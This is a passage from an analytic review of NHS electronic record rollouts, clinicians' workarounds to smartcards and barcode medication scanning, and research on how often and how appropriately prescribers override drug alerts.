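The summaries contained errors. One still listed eye drops the patient had stopped using, and others left out drugs from a hospital clinic or a pharmacy abroad. One patient, born in 1932, had a recorded reaction to penicillin from early childhood. Penicillin was not in wide use in Britain until 1947, so the reaction was more likely to another drug, which someone had miscoded in the GP's record.

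The researchers saw no patient come to harm from such errors, and they credit the clinicians, who compared the summary with the patient's account, the paper notes and their own examination. In the chain from output to correction, these clinicians examined the summaries they opened and often recognised the errors. The sample is too small to rule out occasional harm. Clinicians did not open a summary in all 214 consultations, but even if they had, seeing no harm would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.4%.

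The benefits were also hard to observe. In one case a nurse took a telephone request that seemed trivial, saw twelve current medicines on the summary, realised that the caller was seriously ill and moved the call up the queue. But the team saw no consultation in which the summary unequivocally made care safer. Clinicians who had no summary tended to err on the side of caution. The researchers thought the summary might still prevent a rare, serious medication error.

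Consultations were slightly longer when clinicians opened the summary, although policymakers had expected it to shorten them. The median was 10 minutes with the summary and 9 without it, and for nurses it was 15 and 12. Clinicians may have opened it for more complicated patients, and the pattern varied between districts. Clinicians spent some of the extra time checking. For example, a nurse who saw a long list of unfamiliar drugs would look them up or ask a colleague.

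### How hospital staff adapted to the new record systems

Sheikh's group studied the detailed hospital record in two papers, both titled *Implementation and adoption of nationwide electronic health records in secondary care*. The interim paper (Robertson, Cresswell and colleagues, 2010) covers five hospital and mental health trusts. The final paper (Sheikh, Cornford and colleagues, 2011) covers twelve sites over 30 months, with 431 interviews and 590 hours of observation. Each site was installing Lorenzo, Cerner's Millennium, or RiO, which was designed for mental health and community services.

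Very few of the staff were hostile to electronic records. In the first five trusts, Robertson and colleagues heard adamant opposition to the programme from only one clinician, and he favoured healthcare computing in general. Managers had recommended many of the early interviewees, so the researchers may have missed some of the angriest staff. Most of the complaints they heard were about particular products. One consultant said a task took him at least 20 minutes on the new system because the screens were slow to move on, compared with 10 minutes or less on paper forms.

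Staff who could not make the software suit their work found ways around it. When the screen froze, some took a screenshot of the notes they had just typed and put a printout in the paper file. Some said they needed to "trick the system" when it required an entry that made no sense for their patient. In most hospitals, clinicians still wrote on paper while with the patient, sometimes on the back of used sheets, and typed up the notes afterwards. A consultant psychiatrist said he used RiO less than 10% of the time because his junior doctor entered the information on the ward.

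These habits kept the clinic moving, and most of them are easy to defend. Doctors assessing a disturbed patient in an emergency department at night, for example, have good reason not to type at the same time. But the habits also make it harder to tell from the electronic record who did what, and when. A note typed at the end of a clinic shows the time it was typed, and an entry a junior makes for a consultant shows the junior's login. Sheikh and colleagues found that invented or ill-fitting entries could distort the data managers used to monitor the hospital's activity.

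Hospitals wanted to fix the software instead, but at first they had little power because they were not parties to the contracts. An IT manager said a change request went from one approving group to another before it reached a developer, who would explain that the next three monthly versions were already full. From 2010, hospitals using Cerner's product had more freedom to configure it. Staff from some Lorenzo sites travelled to Chennai, India, to work alongside the programmers.

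In most cases, the systems came to fit local work better over time, and some of the early frustration eased. Where neither the software nor the work could adjust, staff relied on other systems or used only parts of the new one. This suggests that local tailoring made staff more willing to use the systems, but neither paper reports rates of use before and after a change, so the size of the effect is unknown. Staff also gained practice over the same months, which would have helped by itself.

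Tailoring had critics too. An interviewee at one supplier estimated that configuring the system locally could cost 50% more per installation. A colleague there, a former NHS clinician, thought hospitals should first agree to standardise how they treated patients, and the software would follow. Some differences between hospitals are surely just habit, but that was not true of the ones that mattered most to the people using the systems, such as whether there was a computer in the room with the patient.

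### One smartcard for an emergency department

In December 2006, South Warwickshire General Hospitals NHS Trust installed a new patient administration system under the national programme. To open a record, staff had to identify themselves with a personal smartcard and a passcode, and each login took 60 to 90 seconds. Assuming a modest 30 logins per shift, a doctor would have spent 30 to 45 minutes waiting. By late January 2007, the trust's board had agreed that clinicians in part of the emergency department could share cards, according to Digital Health's *South Warwickshire authorises shared smartcard use* (2007).

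The trust argued that patients should not have to wait for a computer. It said the arrangement covered only two machines, in a secure area that only the department's clinicians could enter, and that the national policy on acceptable use allowed for teams working together. Its acting head of IT reported that the helpdesk had logged no incidents, and told the board that staff mostly used these computers to look up test results, which didn't require a smartcard. Sharing was therefore less risky, but staff also had less reason to do it.

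The BMA objected that sharing disrupted the audit trail, the log of who has looked at which parts of a record. If several doctors work under one card, the log still has a name beside every action, but that person may have been with another patient. An investigator could not then tell from the log which doctor had seen an allergy warning. The association's chairman, James Johnson, also criticised the login rules. In Digital Health's *BMA chair says smart card policy ‘preposterous’* (2007), he called sharing "totally unacceptable" and proposed a quicker personal device, such as one staff could press against a reader.

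The official response was more lenient than the rules. Hogge (2007) points out that NHS Connecting for Health had advised in July 2006 that sharing smart cards was misconduct and could lead to disciplinary action (*South Warwickshire clinicians sharing smart cards*, a post for the Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign). On 1 February 2007, the agency said that individual trusts were ultimately responsible for security and that there was no question of South Warwickshire having compromised confidentiality. The agency was already paying for upgrades to shorten the login, and the trust promised to review the sharing arrangement when they arrived.

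In an answer to Parliament on 5 March, recorded in Hansard's *Medical Records* (2007), the government said that local organisations dealt with card sharing and that there was no evidence that cards had passed beyond teams with a legitimate need to see the records. It conceded that sharing could undermine the assurance of confidentiality. The lack of evidence is weak reassurance, because the government named audit trails in the same answer as one of the checks on users, and a shared card stops an audit trail from identifying the user.

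South Warwickshire's managers at least knew about the workaround there and could end it. The trust described it as unique, but in the following years Sheikh and colleagues found staff at their sites leaving cards in terminals to avoid the long login. One researcher watched a student question an elderly patient while a card was in the laptop and the healthcare professional was out of the room. Anything typed then would presumably have been recorded under the cardholder's name.

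### Systems, accounts and records are not use

Officials could report impressive totals for the Summary Care Record while clinicians hardly used it. The figures below come from Greenhalgh and colleagues, except the fifth, which is calculated from their percentages. Primary care trusts were the local NHS bodies responsible for services such as general practice.

| What someone counted | Figure |
|---|---|
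| Primary care trusts committed to the summary, May 2010 | 113 of 152 |
| Primary care trusts that had begun to create summaries | 16 |
| People who had received a letter about it | 29.8 million |
| Summaries in existence | 1.5 million |
| Consultations in the three districts with a summary available | About 19% |
| Consultations in the three districts in which a clinician opened one | 4% |

Every figure in the table is accurate, but only the last describes something a clinician did with a patient. Even that figure is a generous measure of use, because clinicians may open a summary without reading it. In hospitals, where clinicians usually had to switch programs to see a summary, staff across the three districts opened fewer than 30 a week in total.

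Account numbers are no better as a measure. Hansard records about 320,000 people registered for smartcards at the end of January 2007, and around 50,000 separate users on a typical working day. Since the auditors' figures for April 2006, registrations had grown by about half but daily users by only about a ninth. Many registered staff would have been off shift or had no need to log in that day, so the gap does not prove rejection. Card sharing also makes the count of daily users too low.

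By December 2010, 78 of the 377 sites due to have a detailed record system had begun installing one. According to Sheikh and colleagues' counts for each product, 55 of the 78 were mental health, community or primary care sites using RiO. Lorenzo had reached eight sites, with limited functions. A site could count as having begun even if the software was running in only one small department.

Other countries have run into the same problem. Every Norwegian citizen had a summary record by 2017, but Dyb and Warth (2018) observed in *The Norwegian National Summary Care Record* that little was known about how health professionals used it. Scotland did better by counting uses. *The role and benefits of accessing primary care patient records*, a systematic review, cites 230,000 accesses a month to Scotland's emergency summary, for a population of about 5 million. This is strong evidence that Scottish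 staff used their system, but it can't be compared with England's 21% because the figure doesn't include the number of consultations in which staff could have viewed a record.

### How far the early sites represent the rest

Both teams studied early adopters, and it is not obvious which way this biases the results. Sheikh and colleagues considered their hospitals something like a worst case, because they met every fault before anyone knew how to fix it. But they also noted that the programme had often chosen these hospitals for their leadership or IT record, and that many received money and technical help that later hospitals were unlikely to get. The researchers doubted that later sites would have a much easier time, because they thought the hardest part was changing how an organisation works, which better software would not do.

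The Summary Care Record gives a partial test of whether a late start helps, since one of the three districts joined only with the national roll-out. Its clinicians took up the summary faster than those in the two early districts. It also had keen managers, few influential opponents and GP software that was nearly all compatible, whereas in one of the early districts leading local doctors opposed the scheme. The late start may have helped, but three districts are too few to separate its effect from those of the other advantages. The 21% is best read as the result for those out-of-hours and walk-in centres in those years, with software that opened the summary in one click.

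There is some evidence from beyond the early sites, though it comes from managers. Clarke, Adamson and colleagues (2015), in *Implementing electronic patient record systems (EPRs)*, surveyed 59 chief information officers and heads of records projects at NHS trusts throughout England, and interviewed eight. By then the national programme had ended and trusts were choosing their own systems. Respondents still named getting clinicians involved among the main difficulties.

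## Observation of refusal and workarounds in hospitals

Sheikh's researchers met almost no open opposition in the English hospitals they visited. But doctors at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles forced managers to switch off a new ordering system in January 2003, about three months after its launch.

### The revolt at Cedars-Sinai

The system, Patient Care Expert (PCX), was a computerised physician order entry system. Doctors typed their orders for drugs and tests into a computer instead of writing them on paper, and the software warned of problems such as dangerous drug interactions. Digital Health's *Cedars-Sinai Suspends Use of New Clinical IT System* (2003) reported that doctors complained PCX endangered patients and required too much work. The cardiologist Mark Urman, quoted in DocNotes' *cedars sinai medical center suspends cpoe* (2003), said it presented "too many safety issues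 in the care of our patients" and should be put on hold until it was improved.

The Washington Post returned to the story in March 2005, and several websites reproduced parts of its article. SS (2005), in *Wash. Post on Cedars-Sinai CPOE failure*, highlighted the case of a doctor named Uman. The recommended dose of one drug was 928 mg, but he ordered 1 gram because pharmacies dispense it in multiples of 250 mg. PCX rejected the order, although his dose was only 8% above the recommended one and the next dose down, 750 mg, would have been 19% below it.

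Doctors also complained about the number of alerts. Harold, a former chief of staff, admitted that the annoying ones probably included "one life-saving alert", so switching PCX off removed some protection. It is unclear whether patients were safer afterwards, because the evidence that PCX was dangerous comes from the doctors' own testimony. Judging this fairly would require error rates with and without the system.

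People at the hospital disagreed about what had gone wrong. LinuxMedNews' *WP* (2005) gives the cost as $35 million and quotes the Post's description of a slow, clunky system built in-house, with only a fraction of the hospital's 2,000 doctors involved. In NBC News' *Cedars-Sinai doctors cling to pen and paper*, the nursing chief, Linda Burnes Bolton, attributed the problems "first and foremost" to change. The same article describes a heated confrontation at which several hundred doctors demanded an end to the experiment. According to California Healthline's *Cedars-Sinai Will Not Restart Computer Physician Order Entry System Before 2006*, the hospital later considered its own software and other systems without choosing a replacement.

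### Three explanations of resistance

By 2005, according to SS, Cedars-Sinai was waiting for better technology and perhaps for younger doctors comfortable with computers. These two hopes match two common explanations of resistance. The first is that the system is slow, confusing or wrong, and the second is that its users dislike computers or change.

A third explanation is that resistance depends on how a system fits the way an organisation distributes work and power. A system that moves a task from nurses to doctors will please one group and anger the other, however well it is built. Markus (1980), in *Power, Politics and MIS Implementation*, argued for this view from case histories of business software and objected to two rival explanations, technical faults and users' lack of participation. Her objection to the participation argument is relevant to NPfIT, whose critics put so much weight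 on consultation, because consulting a group that will lose authority may only show its members what they are about to lose.

The three explanations lead to different predictions. If the people are the cause, they should resist from the start. If the system is the cause, it should fail wherever a hospital installs it. If the fit is the cause, the same software should work well in one hospital and badly in another, and resistance should grow when the software disturbs relations between groups.

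Events at three hospitals that introduced clinical information systems fit the third prediction best. At a new community hospital, a committee of doctors, nurses and other staff chose the software, and everyone knew on joining that they would have to use it. Doctors lost up to two hours a day to it, and they grumbled. Eighteen months later, a second module required them to type in the care instructions they had previously given nurses aloud. Some nurses then refused to remove a drip or take blood until the doctor had entered the order. The doctors felt that the system was undermining their standing with the nurses and went to the chief executive as a group.

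Managers pressed on, and when six doctors refused to use the system, the board barred them from admitting patients. The dispute about software became one about who ran the hospital. Some doctors resigned, the emergency department could no longer function, and the provincial health ministry dismissed the chief executive. About a quarter of the system's functions remained.

A university hospital bought the same software, and everyone there eventually used it. When the pharmacy module arrived, the junior doctors considered it unsafe and threatened to hand back their access keys. Managers withdrew the module, had it improved, and slowed down the schedule. At the third hospital, which had different software, managers chose the surgical wards as the pilot site because the surgeons were keen. The surgeons turned against the system after it gave them tedious data entry and brought them into conflict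 with the nurses and then the pharmacists. Managers threatened to give the surgeons' beds to more cooperative doctors, but colleagues refused to fill them, and the hospital withdrew the system from the surgical wards within a year.

Dislike of computers can't explain why surgeons who began as enthusiasts turned against the system. The same product also succeeded in one hospital and failed in another, so faulty software alone can't be the cause. Software quality still mattered, since the successful hospital also repaired its system. These histories come mainly from interviews, partly with people known for extreme reactions, and three hospitals are too few to separate the effect of the managers' response from other differences between them. They do show how managers can lose useful information. The doctors first complained about specific faults that managers could have fixed, but after managers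 ignored or punished those who complained, changing the software no longer addressed the dispute.

### Barcode scanning on the drug round

Nurses on a drug round more often change how they use a system than refuse to use it. Observers have studied this most closely with barcode scanners. The nurse scans the drug packet and the patient's wristband, and the software compares both with the prescription and gives an alert if they do not match. In AI oversight the clinician checks the computer instead, but both arrangements depend on a busy person completing a step that nearly always finds nothing wrong.

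Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, combined five methods to study five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched and shadowed nurses at two hospitals, interviewed staff and managers, attended meetings about the scanners, used one hospital's formal exercise in predicting how the process might fail, and analysed a month of computer records from four hospitals. They needed several methods because computer records are unlikely to show some workarounds that an observer can see, such as a nurse carrying spare copies of her patients' barcodes. They found 15 types of workaround and divided them into three groups.

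| Group | Types of workaround |
|---|---|
| Omitting a step (7) | Scanning a drug without looking at its name and dose; doctors not reviewing the record of current drugs; giving a drug without reading the conditions attached to it; skipping a second nurse's check, or having her confirm without looking; not checking new orders; not scanning the patient; not scanning the drug |
| Changing the order (1) | Recording a drug as given before the patient has taken it |
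| Adding an unauthorised step (7) | Scanning a copy of the patient's barcode; carrying several patients' drugs at once; scanning a label already separated from its drug; scanning one packet several times; taking the scanner into the room while the screen with the alarm stays in the corridor; recording a full dose after giving part of it; muting the alarms |

Koppel and colleagues traced these workarounds to 31 probable causes: 12 organisational, 11 technological, 3 environmental, 3 related to the task and 2 to the patient. Batteries died, patients chewed or soaked their wristbands, and pharmacies sent a 10 mg tablet for a 20 mg dose. Some barcodes would not scan because labels reminding nurses to scan covered them. Organisational and technological causes contributed to all 15 types of workaround, so retraining nurses alone would leave most of the problem in place.

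The computer records covered overrides, in which a nurse recorded a drug as given without a confirming scan. Nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of 307,698 drug administrations and for 4.2% of 142,203 patient identifications. The software asked for a reason each time. In about 77% of the drug overrides, the nurse reported only that the barcode would not scan, which leaves unclear whether the fault was in the label, the scanner or something else. A missing or unreadable wristband accounted for 60% of the patient identification overrides.

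Koppel and colleagues acknowledge that these rates do not measure how common workarounds are. The rates include overrides that a nurse records openly after finding a torn barcode and reading the label carefully, but they miss a nurse who scans a spare copy of a wristband, because that scan produces no override.

The scanners also caught mistakes. In one year at the four hospitals, 23,828 alerts apparently led nurses to change what they were doing, for example by fetching a different drug or going to a different patient. Such alerts were rare for any one nurse, at nearly four per 1,000 scans, but they add up to many averted errors across the hospitals, even if some were false.

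### How a skipped check leaves a perfect record

A patient may be asleep with his wristband under the blanket when a night-time dose is due. The barcode system requires the nurse to scan the wristband, so she can either wake him or override the scan and give a reason. Koppel and colleagues saw nurses avoid both by keeping copies of patients' barcodes on doorjambs, supply cupboards, their belts or their own arms.

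Suppose this nurse carries a ring of copied labels for the patients in her section. She scans the drug and then the copy of the sleeping man's label. The software gives no alert because the drug matches the prescription for the patient on the label, so she walks to the bed and gives the dose. Nobody has checked that the person in the bed is the patient on the label. If she has walked into the wrong room, or if two patients swapped beds that afternoon, the wrong patient gets the drug even though the screen shows a match.

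The database then records a drug scan, a patient scan and a time, just as it would after a proper bedside check. A manager who judges the ward by its scanning rate will count this dose as a success and an honest override as a failure. Pressure to raise the rate can therefore lead nurses to replace overrides, which managers can see, with this hidden workaround.

An unreadable barcode on a drug can lead to the same result. If a dose is four 50 mg tablets and one packet is torn, the nurse can scan an intact packet twice. The computer records four correct tablets, but the torn packet may hold a different strength or a similar-looking drug.

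### Do workarounds lead to errors?

Koppel and colleagues listed the errors that each workaround could cause but did not measure harm. The Dutch researchers van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues later tested whether workarounds and errors occur together. Their 2018 study, *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration*, analysed 5,793 drug administrations to 1,230 patients. Trained pharmacy students accompanied the nurses, who knew they were being watched but not exactly what the students were recording. Nurses used at least one workaround in about two-thirds of administrations. In 36% of those cases they did not scan at all, and in another 28% they had problems scanning the patient, for example because a wristband was missing.

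The odds of an error were about three times as high when the nurse had used a workaround (adjusted odds ratio 3.06, 95% confidence interval 2.49 to 3.78). The risk rises by a smaller factor than the odds. If, hypothetically, 10% of medication administrations without a workaround contained an error, this odds ratio would imply errors in about 25% of those with a workaround.

This association is strong, but it does not show that the workarounds caused the errors. Omissions, in which the patient did not get a prescribed drug, made up 78% of the errors. Scanning one drug does not reveal that another is missing from the trolley, and a missing drug might cause both an omission and a departure from the procedure. Scanners are much better suited to catching unordered drugs and wrong doses, which made up only 14% of the errors.

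Workload may also cause both workarounds and errors. Van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues (2020) analysed the same observations again in *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*. They found that the odds of a workaround were 5.6 times as high when a ward had six or more patients per nurse as when it had five or fewer, and 3.6 times as high on the evening round as on the morning round. A nurse with too many patients may both skip the scan and forget a tablet, and she might still forget the tablet if she scanned everything. The student observers had instructions to step in if they saw a potentially dangerous error and never had to, so most of the errors were probably minor, unless the students failed to recognise some of the serious ones.

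Mulac, Mathiesen and colleagues (2021), in *Barcode medication administration technology use in hospital practice*, observed 44 nurses giving 884 drugs to 213 patients on two wards of a Norwegian hospital. The nurses did not scan 29% of the drugs or 20% of the patients' wristbands. Of the 259 unscanned drugs, 196 had no barcode, so the nurses could have scanned only the other 63. They scanned 91% of the drugs that had barcodes.

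For 11 patients, scanning stopped a nurse from giving a drug that someone had wrongly put in the patient's drawer. That is about one catch for every 57 drugs scanned, a far higher rate than in the American hospitals. One likely reason is that Norwegian nurses packed and labelled the drugs by hand on the ward, which gave them more chances to make mistakes. At the same error rate, four or five of the 259 unscanned drugs would have been wrong, though nurses who skip the scan may check the label more carefully.

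Some of the nurses told Mulac and colleagues that they were scanning because an observer was present, and several admitted they did not use the scanner every day. Observation probably makes nurses look more compliant than they are, in Norway and elsewhere, so observers are more likely to underestimate skipped checks than to overestimate them.

### Scanning after the launch

Most of these studies observed a hospital at a single point in time, but *Barcode medication administration system use and safety implications* (2025) followed five wards of a London NHS trust for the first 16 months after scanners arrived, using records of 613,868 drug administrations. Nurses scanned between 5.6% and 67% of drugs, depending on the ward, and rates fell over time in four of the five. On the busiest ward, the rate fell from about 25% to about 5%, so nurses had nearly stopped using the system, though no one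 had announced a decision to stop. The period included the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, which made it harder to take equipment into isolation rooms and may explain part of the decline.

When nurses on four of the wards did not scan a drug, the reason they selected most often was "barcode unreadable". That option came first on the dropdown menu, and observers elsewhere in the trust saw nurses dismiss the prompt without trying to scan. Similarly, a doctor at the successful university hospital described above ticked "bullet wound", the first reason listed on the X-ray form, for every patient as a joke. The physician in charge of the software responded by sending him a referral for a psychiatric consultation. "Barcode unreadable" was a more believable reason, so a manager in London might have trusted the figures and bought better labels even if the nurses had not tried to scan.

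Some barcodes really were unreadable. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a 2024 study of children's wards, describes liquid medicines that dripped onto their own labels, laptops that staff had taken for other tasks, and broken printers that delayed replacement wristbands. But the London managers could not tell from the dropdown menu whether a barcode was unreadable or a nurse had skipped the scan to save time.

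When nurses did scan, the alerts often led them to change what they were doing. On four of the wards in September 2020, they did so after 37% of mismatch alerts and after 82% of alerts about the wrong wristband. Many of the remaining alerts were false. For example, a nurse who used two 2.5 mg tablets for a 5 mg dose could trigger a warning about the wrong medication even though the dose was correct.

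One London ward was an exception. After a senior nurse there ran a friendly competition and talked with her colleagues about what made scanning difficult, the share of drugs scanned rose from under 20% to over 55%. Researchers elsewhere in the city got a smaller improvement with weekly feedback that praised good performance. Scan4Safety's *Research shows simple feedback dramatically improves NHS staff engagement with barcode scanning* gives the increase as from 15% to 38%, which still left most drugs unscanned. These figures don't separate scans at the bedside from scans of a copied barcode, so a competition to raise them needs someone to observe how the nurses scan.

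A larger British evaluation may help. According to its November 2025 protocol, *Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings*, researchers will observe 1,200 doses at each of three trusts, on wards with high, medium and low scanner use, and analyse the alert logs.

### Workarounds that protect patients

Many nurses would object to treating all these departures from procedure as failures. For *“I know I shouldn't but …” the inevitable tension of using workarounds*, Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2025) observed nurses using electronic medication records over 91 shifts on six wards of two Australian hospitals. The fieldwork appears to date from around 2010, judging by its ethics approval numbers, but the dilemmas it describes do not depend on which computers the nurses used.

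The rules required nurses to wheel the computer trolley to every bedside. Nurses often left it at the door when a patient had a resistant infection, because it could carry the bacteria to the next room. They knew this made a medication error more likely, so some had a colleague read out the prescription from the door. In other cases, a prescription had expired and no doctor was available to renew it. Nurses then had to either withhold a drug the patient needed or break the rules and risk their jobs by giving it.

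Nurses also broke the rules to look efficient. At one of the hospitals, the software displayed a warning beside the name of any patient whose drugs were overdue, where the whole ward could see it. Nurses thought the warning would make colleagues see them as lazy or unable to cope. Some prepared several patients' drugs at once and wrote the bed numbers on alcohol wipes. Others marked late drugs as "delayed" in the computer, which removed the warning. For certain drugs, two nurses had to check the dose together at the bedside, but the second sometimes signed in advance and did not go. This is similar to a doctor approving an AI-drafted letter without reading it.

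*Errors and discrepancies in the administration of intravenous infusions*, a 2018 study of hospitals in England, found that when nurses thought a prescription was wrong, they sometimes gave what they believed was the correct version without having the order changed. Several were right. One, however, assumed that an unusual antibiotic prescription was a mistake and "corrected" it, when the doctor had intended it as written. To the nurses, the wrong correction would have felt the same as the right ones.

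The following examples show why it is hard to be for or against workarounds in general.

| Workaround | What it gains | What happens to the check | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague reads out the prescription from the door of an isolation room | Less risk of spreading infection | A second person still compares the drug with the prescription | A normal administration |
| The nurse overrides a torn barcode and reads the label herself | The patient gets the drug on time | A person does it instead of the scanner | An override with a reason |
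| The nurse corrects a prescription without telling the doctor | The right dose, if she is right | Nobody checks her judgement | A prescription that differs from what the patient got |
| The nurse scans a copy of the wristband | Time, and the patient's sleep | Nobody confirms the patient's identity | A complete scan |
| The second nurse signs without going to the bedside | Time | One person does the work of two | Two signatures |

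The most important feature of a workaround is whether something else does the job of the skipped check. The colleague at the door protects against the same mistake as the computer at the bedside, but the copied wristband gives no protection. The replacement check also has to come in time. *Mindful Workarounds in Bar Code Medication Administration*, by Lichtner and Dowding, points out that scanning can prevent an error only if the nurse completes all the verification steps before giving the drug, and for one patient at a time. A nurse who scans the empty packets at the end of her round updates the record too late to prevent an error.

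It also matters whether other people can see what happened. When a nurse gives the true reason for an override, a pharmacist can replace the bad labels. A false scan or a shared smartcard leaves colleagues and managers relying on a record of something that did not happen. A workaround is also safer when the nurse knows enough to judge the risk and has chosen it for a particular patient. A nurse who leaves the computer outside one infected patient's room has weighed two dangers. If she leaves it in the corridor all evening because the trolley is heavy, she is no longer weighing them, but an observer who saw her at only one door could not tell the difference.

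Koppel and colleagues similarly call workarounds potentially "beneficial, neutral, or dangerous" and doubt that repeating the rules or adding new ones will reduce them. Improving the equipment looks more promising, because it removes the reason for the workaround. In *Facilitators and barriers in using barcode technology to ensure safe medication dispensing*, a 2026 study of pharmacists at a children's hospital, participants said scanning could save time, for instance by replacing a colleague's manual double-check.

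Debono and colleagues argue that disapproval of workarounds may itself contribute to harm, through stress, burnout and resignations. Their evidence is best for stress, since nurses told them about feeling guilty and afraid, but they did not measure whether patients suffered as a result. There is better evidence that disapproval encourages concealment. Nurses lowered their voices to talk about workarounds, and some denied using or tolerating them even though the researchers saw them routinely. One temporary nurse said managers ignored it when a ward needed her to break a rule about who could hold the keys, but that after an incident she would be "hung out to dry". A strict ban gives such a nurse good reason to keep quiet, so managers learn about the rule's defects only when something goes wrong.

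## Computer logs of ignored alerts

Staff can hide a workaround from their managers and may follow the rules more closely while an observer is present. Prescribing software logs the alerts it displays whether or not anyone is watching, so logs cover far more decisions than an observer could. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi hospitals, used the logs of 4.4 million alerts, 95% of which prescribers overrode. For *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) watched prescribers on three cardiology wards of an English hospital and saw 199 alerts, 69% of which were overridden.

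### What an alert log records

An alert appears when an order breaks one of the software's rules about the patient's allergies, age, kidney function or other drugs. The log typically stores the time, the patient, the user, the rule and whether the doctor then changed the order or went ahead with it. Some systems also prompt the doctor to enter a reason.

The log does not record whether the doctor read the alert. Her response time would be a rough clue, but in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found that only two of the 22 systematic reviews they examined reported response times. Their definition of an override includes failing to respond to an alert as well as deliberately dismissing it.

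The reasons recorded for overrides are less informative than they seem. In the Saudi hospitals, 37.7% of overrides had no reason attached. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which the most common reasons were that the doctor would monitor the patient and that the patient had tolerated the drug before. Both are often good reasons. But "will monitor" is also a quick answer for a doctor who wants to dismiss the alert, much as "barcode unreadable" was for nurses in London. The entry doesn't show whether anyone monitored the patient afterwards.

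Acceptances are no easier to interpret than overrides. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), which proposes using overrides as training data for clinical AI, describes three hypothetical clinicians who receive the same advice to start a patient on a heart-failure drug. An experienced doctor checks the patient's kidney function and potassium, and accepts. A nurse practitioner agrees with the advice but has never started a patient on the drug, so he overrides it and refers the patient to a cardiologist. A third clinician accepts because she accepts nearly everything. The log would contain two acceptances and one override, but only the first clinician would have judged whether the advice suited the patient.

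### How often prescribers override drug alerts

Two ranges for the share of alerts ignored are often cited. Singh and colleagues cite both, 49% to 96% from a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues and 46% to 96% from Poly and colleagues. Their similarity is weak evidence that little changed in between, because a range depends entirely on its two most extreme studies. The bottom of the newer range, 46.2%, is the figure Poly's team list for a hospital study by Nanji and colleagues. The summary of that study gives 73.3%, for allergy, drug-interaction and duplicate-drug alerts. The two figures probably cover different sets of alerts, which would mean that the lower end of the range depends on which alerts were counted.

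Newer reviews pool override rates for drug-drug interaction alerts. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) combined 16 studies and found a rate of 90% (95% confidence interval 85% to 95%). O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, included 44 studies and found a rate of 79.8% (73.0% to 86.7%), with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. The 2024 review also reports an I² of 100%, which means that nearly all the variation between its studies reflects real differences rather than chance. The pooled rate is therefore an average across dissimilar systems, and a hospital can't use it to predict its own rate.

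Prescribers override some kinds of alert less often. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined alerts for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain common painkillers. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, or 63%. Emergency staff accepted 96% and rheumatologists 43%. Acceptance varied even more with the patient's history. Clinicians accepted 40% of alerts for patients who had already had a painkiller of this type, and the remaining figures imply that they accepted 912 of 949, about 96%, for patients who had not. Many clinicians seem to have treated earlier use as evidence that the drug was safe for that patient. Random clicking would not produce this pattern, though the clinicians may sometimes have been wrong about the drug's safety.

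### Whether the overrides were right

Someone has to review the patient's chart to find out whether an override was justified. In most of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, pharmacists or doctors did this using fixed criteria for each type of alert, and they agreed well with one another. The share of overrides they rated appropriate still ranged from 29.4% to 100% across studies.

The table compares two of these studies, using the rates that Poly's team list. Nanji and colleagues studied American outpatient clinics between 2009 and 2011. The other study covered six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston in 2016 and 2017. In the intensive care study, the override rates cover all alerts of a type, but the reviewers judged only selected kinds.

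| Type of alert | Clinics: overridden | Clinics: override appropriate | Intensive care: overridden | Intensive care: override appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 83.6% | 83.4% |
| Drug interaction | 60.2% | 12% | 91.9% | 82.0% |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 97.1% | 87.5% |
| Patient's age | 79.0% | 39% | 2.3% | 14.3% |
| Dose | not studied | not studied | 96.8% | 43.9% |
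| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% | not studied | not studied |

In the clinics, prescribers overrode 52.6% of 157,483 alerts, and reviewers judged about 53% of a sample of 600 overrides appropriate. In intensive care, prescribers overrode 88.5% of alerts, and reviewers judged 81.6% of 2,448 overrides appropriate. Multiplying each override rate by the share of overrides judged inappropriate suggests that prescribers wrongly rejected about 25% of all alerts in the clinics and about 16% in intensive care. These estimates are rough because neither set of reviewed overrides was a simple random sample. Still, comparing only the override rates would have made the problem look much worse in intensive care than in the clinics.

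The setting explains part of the difference. Intensive care staff watch their patients closely, so "will monitor" is a more believable reason for overriding an alert there than in a clinic that may not see the patient again for months. The quality of the alerts explains another part, because doctors in the Boston units were right to override some of them. The software warned against paracetamol alone for some patients whose recorded allergy was to a tablet that combines it with the opioid oxycodone. When a doctor switched a patient from one blood thinner to another, the software warned against giving both because it still counted the one being stopped.

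The share of appropriate overrides can also rise because the alerts have got worse, even if prescribers' judgement has not improved. An earlier study of intensive care at the same hospital covered 2009 to 2011, when the hospital used its own record system, with alerts that staff had refined over the years. Prescribers then overrode 74.4% of the kidney alerts, and reviewers judged only 27% of those overrides to be appropriate. In 2015 the hospital moved to a commercial system, which produced about five times as many alerts, including many trivial ones about potassium and magnesium. By 2016 prescribers were overriding 97.1% of kidney alerts, and reviewers judged 87.5% of the overrides they assessed to be appropriate.

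Percentages can mislead about age alerts too. Only 14.3% of age alert overrides were appropriate, the lowest rate in the Boston study, but there were just 21 overrides, so 18 were inappropriate. Doctors followed nearly all the other age alerts. For interaction alerts, 82% of overrides were appropriate, but there were about 1,800 overrides, so more than 300 were inappropriate.

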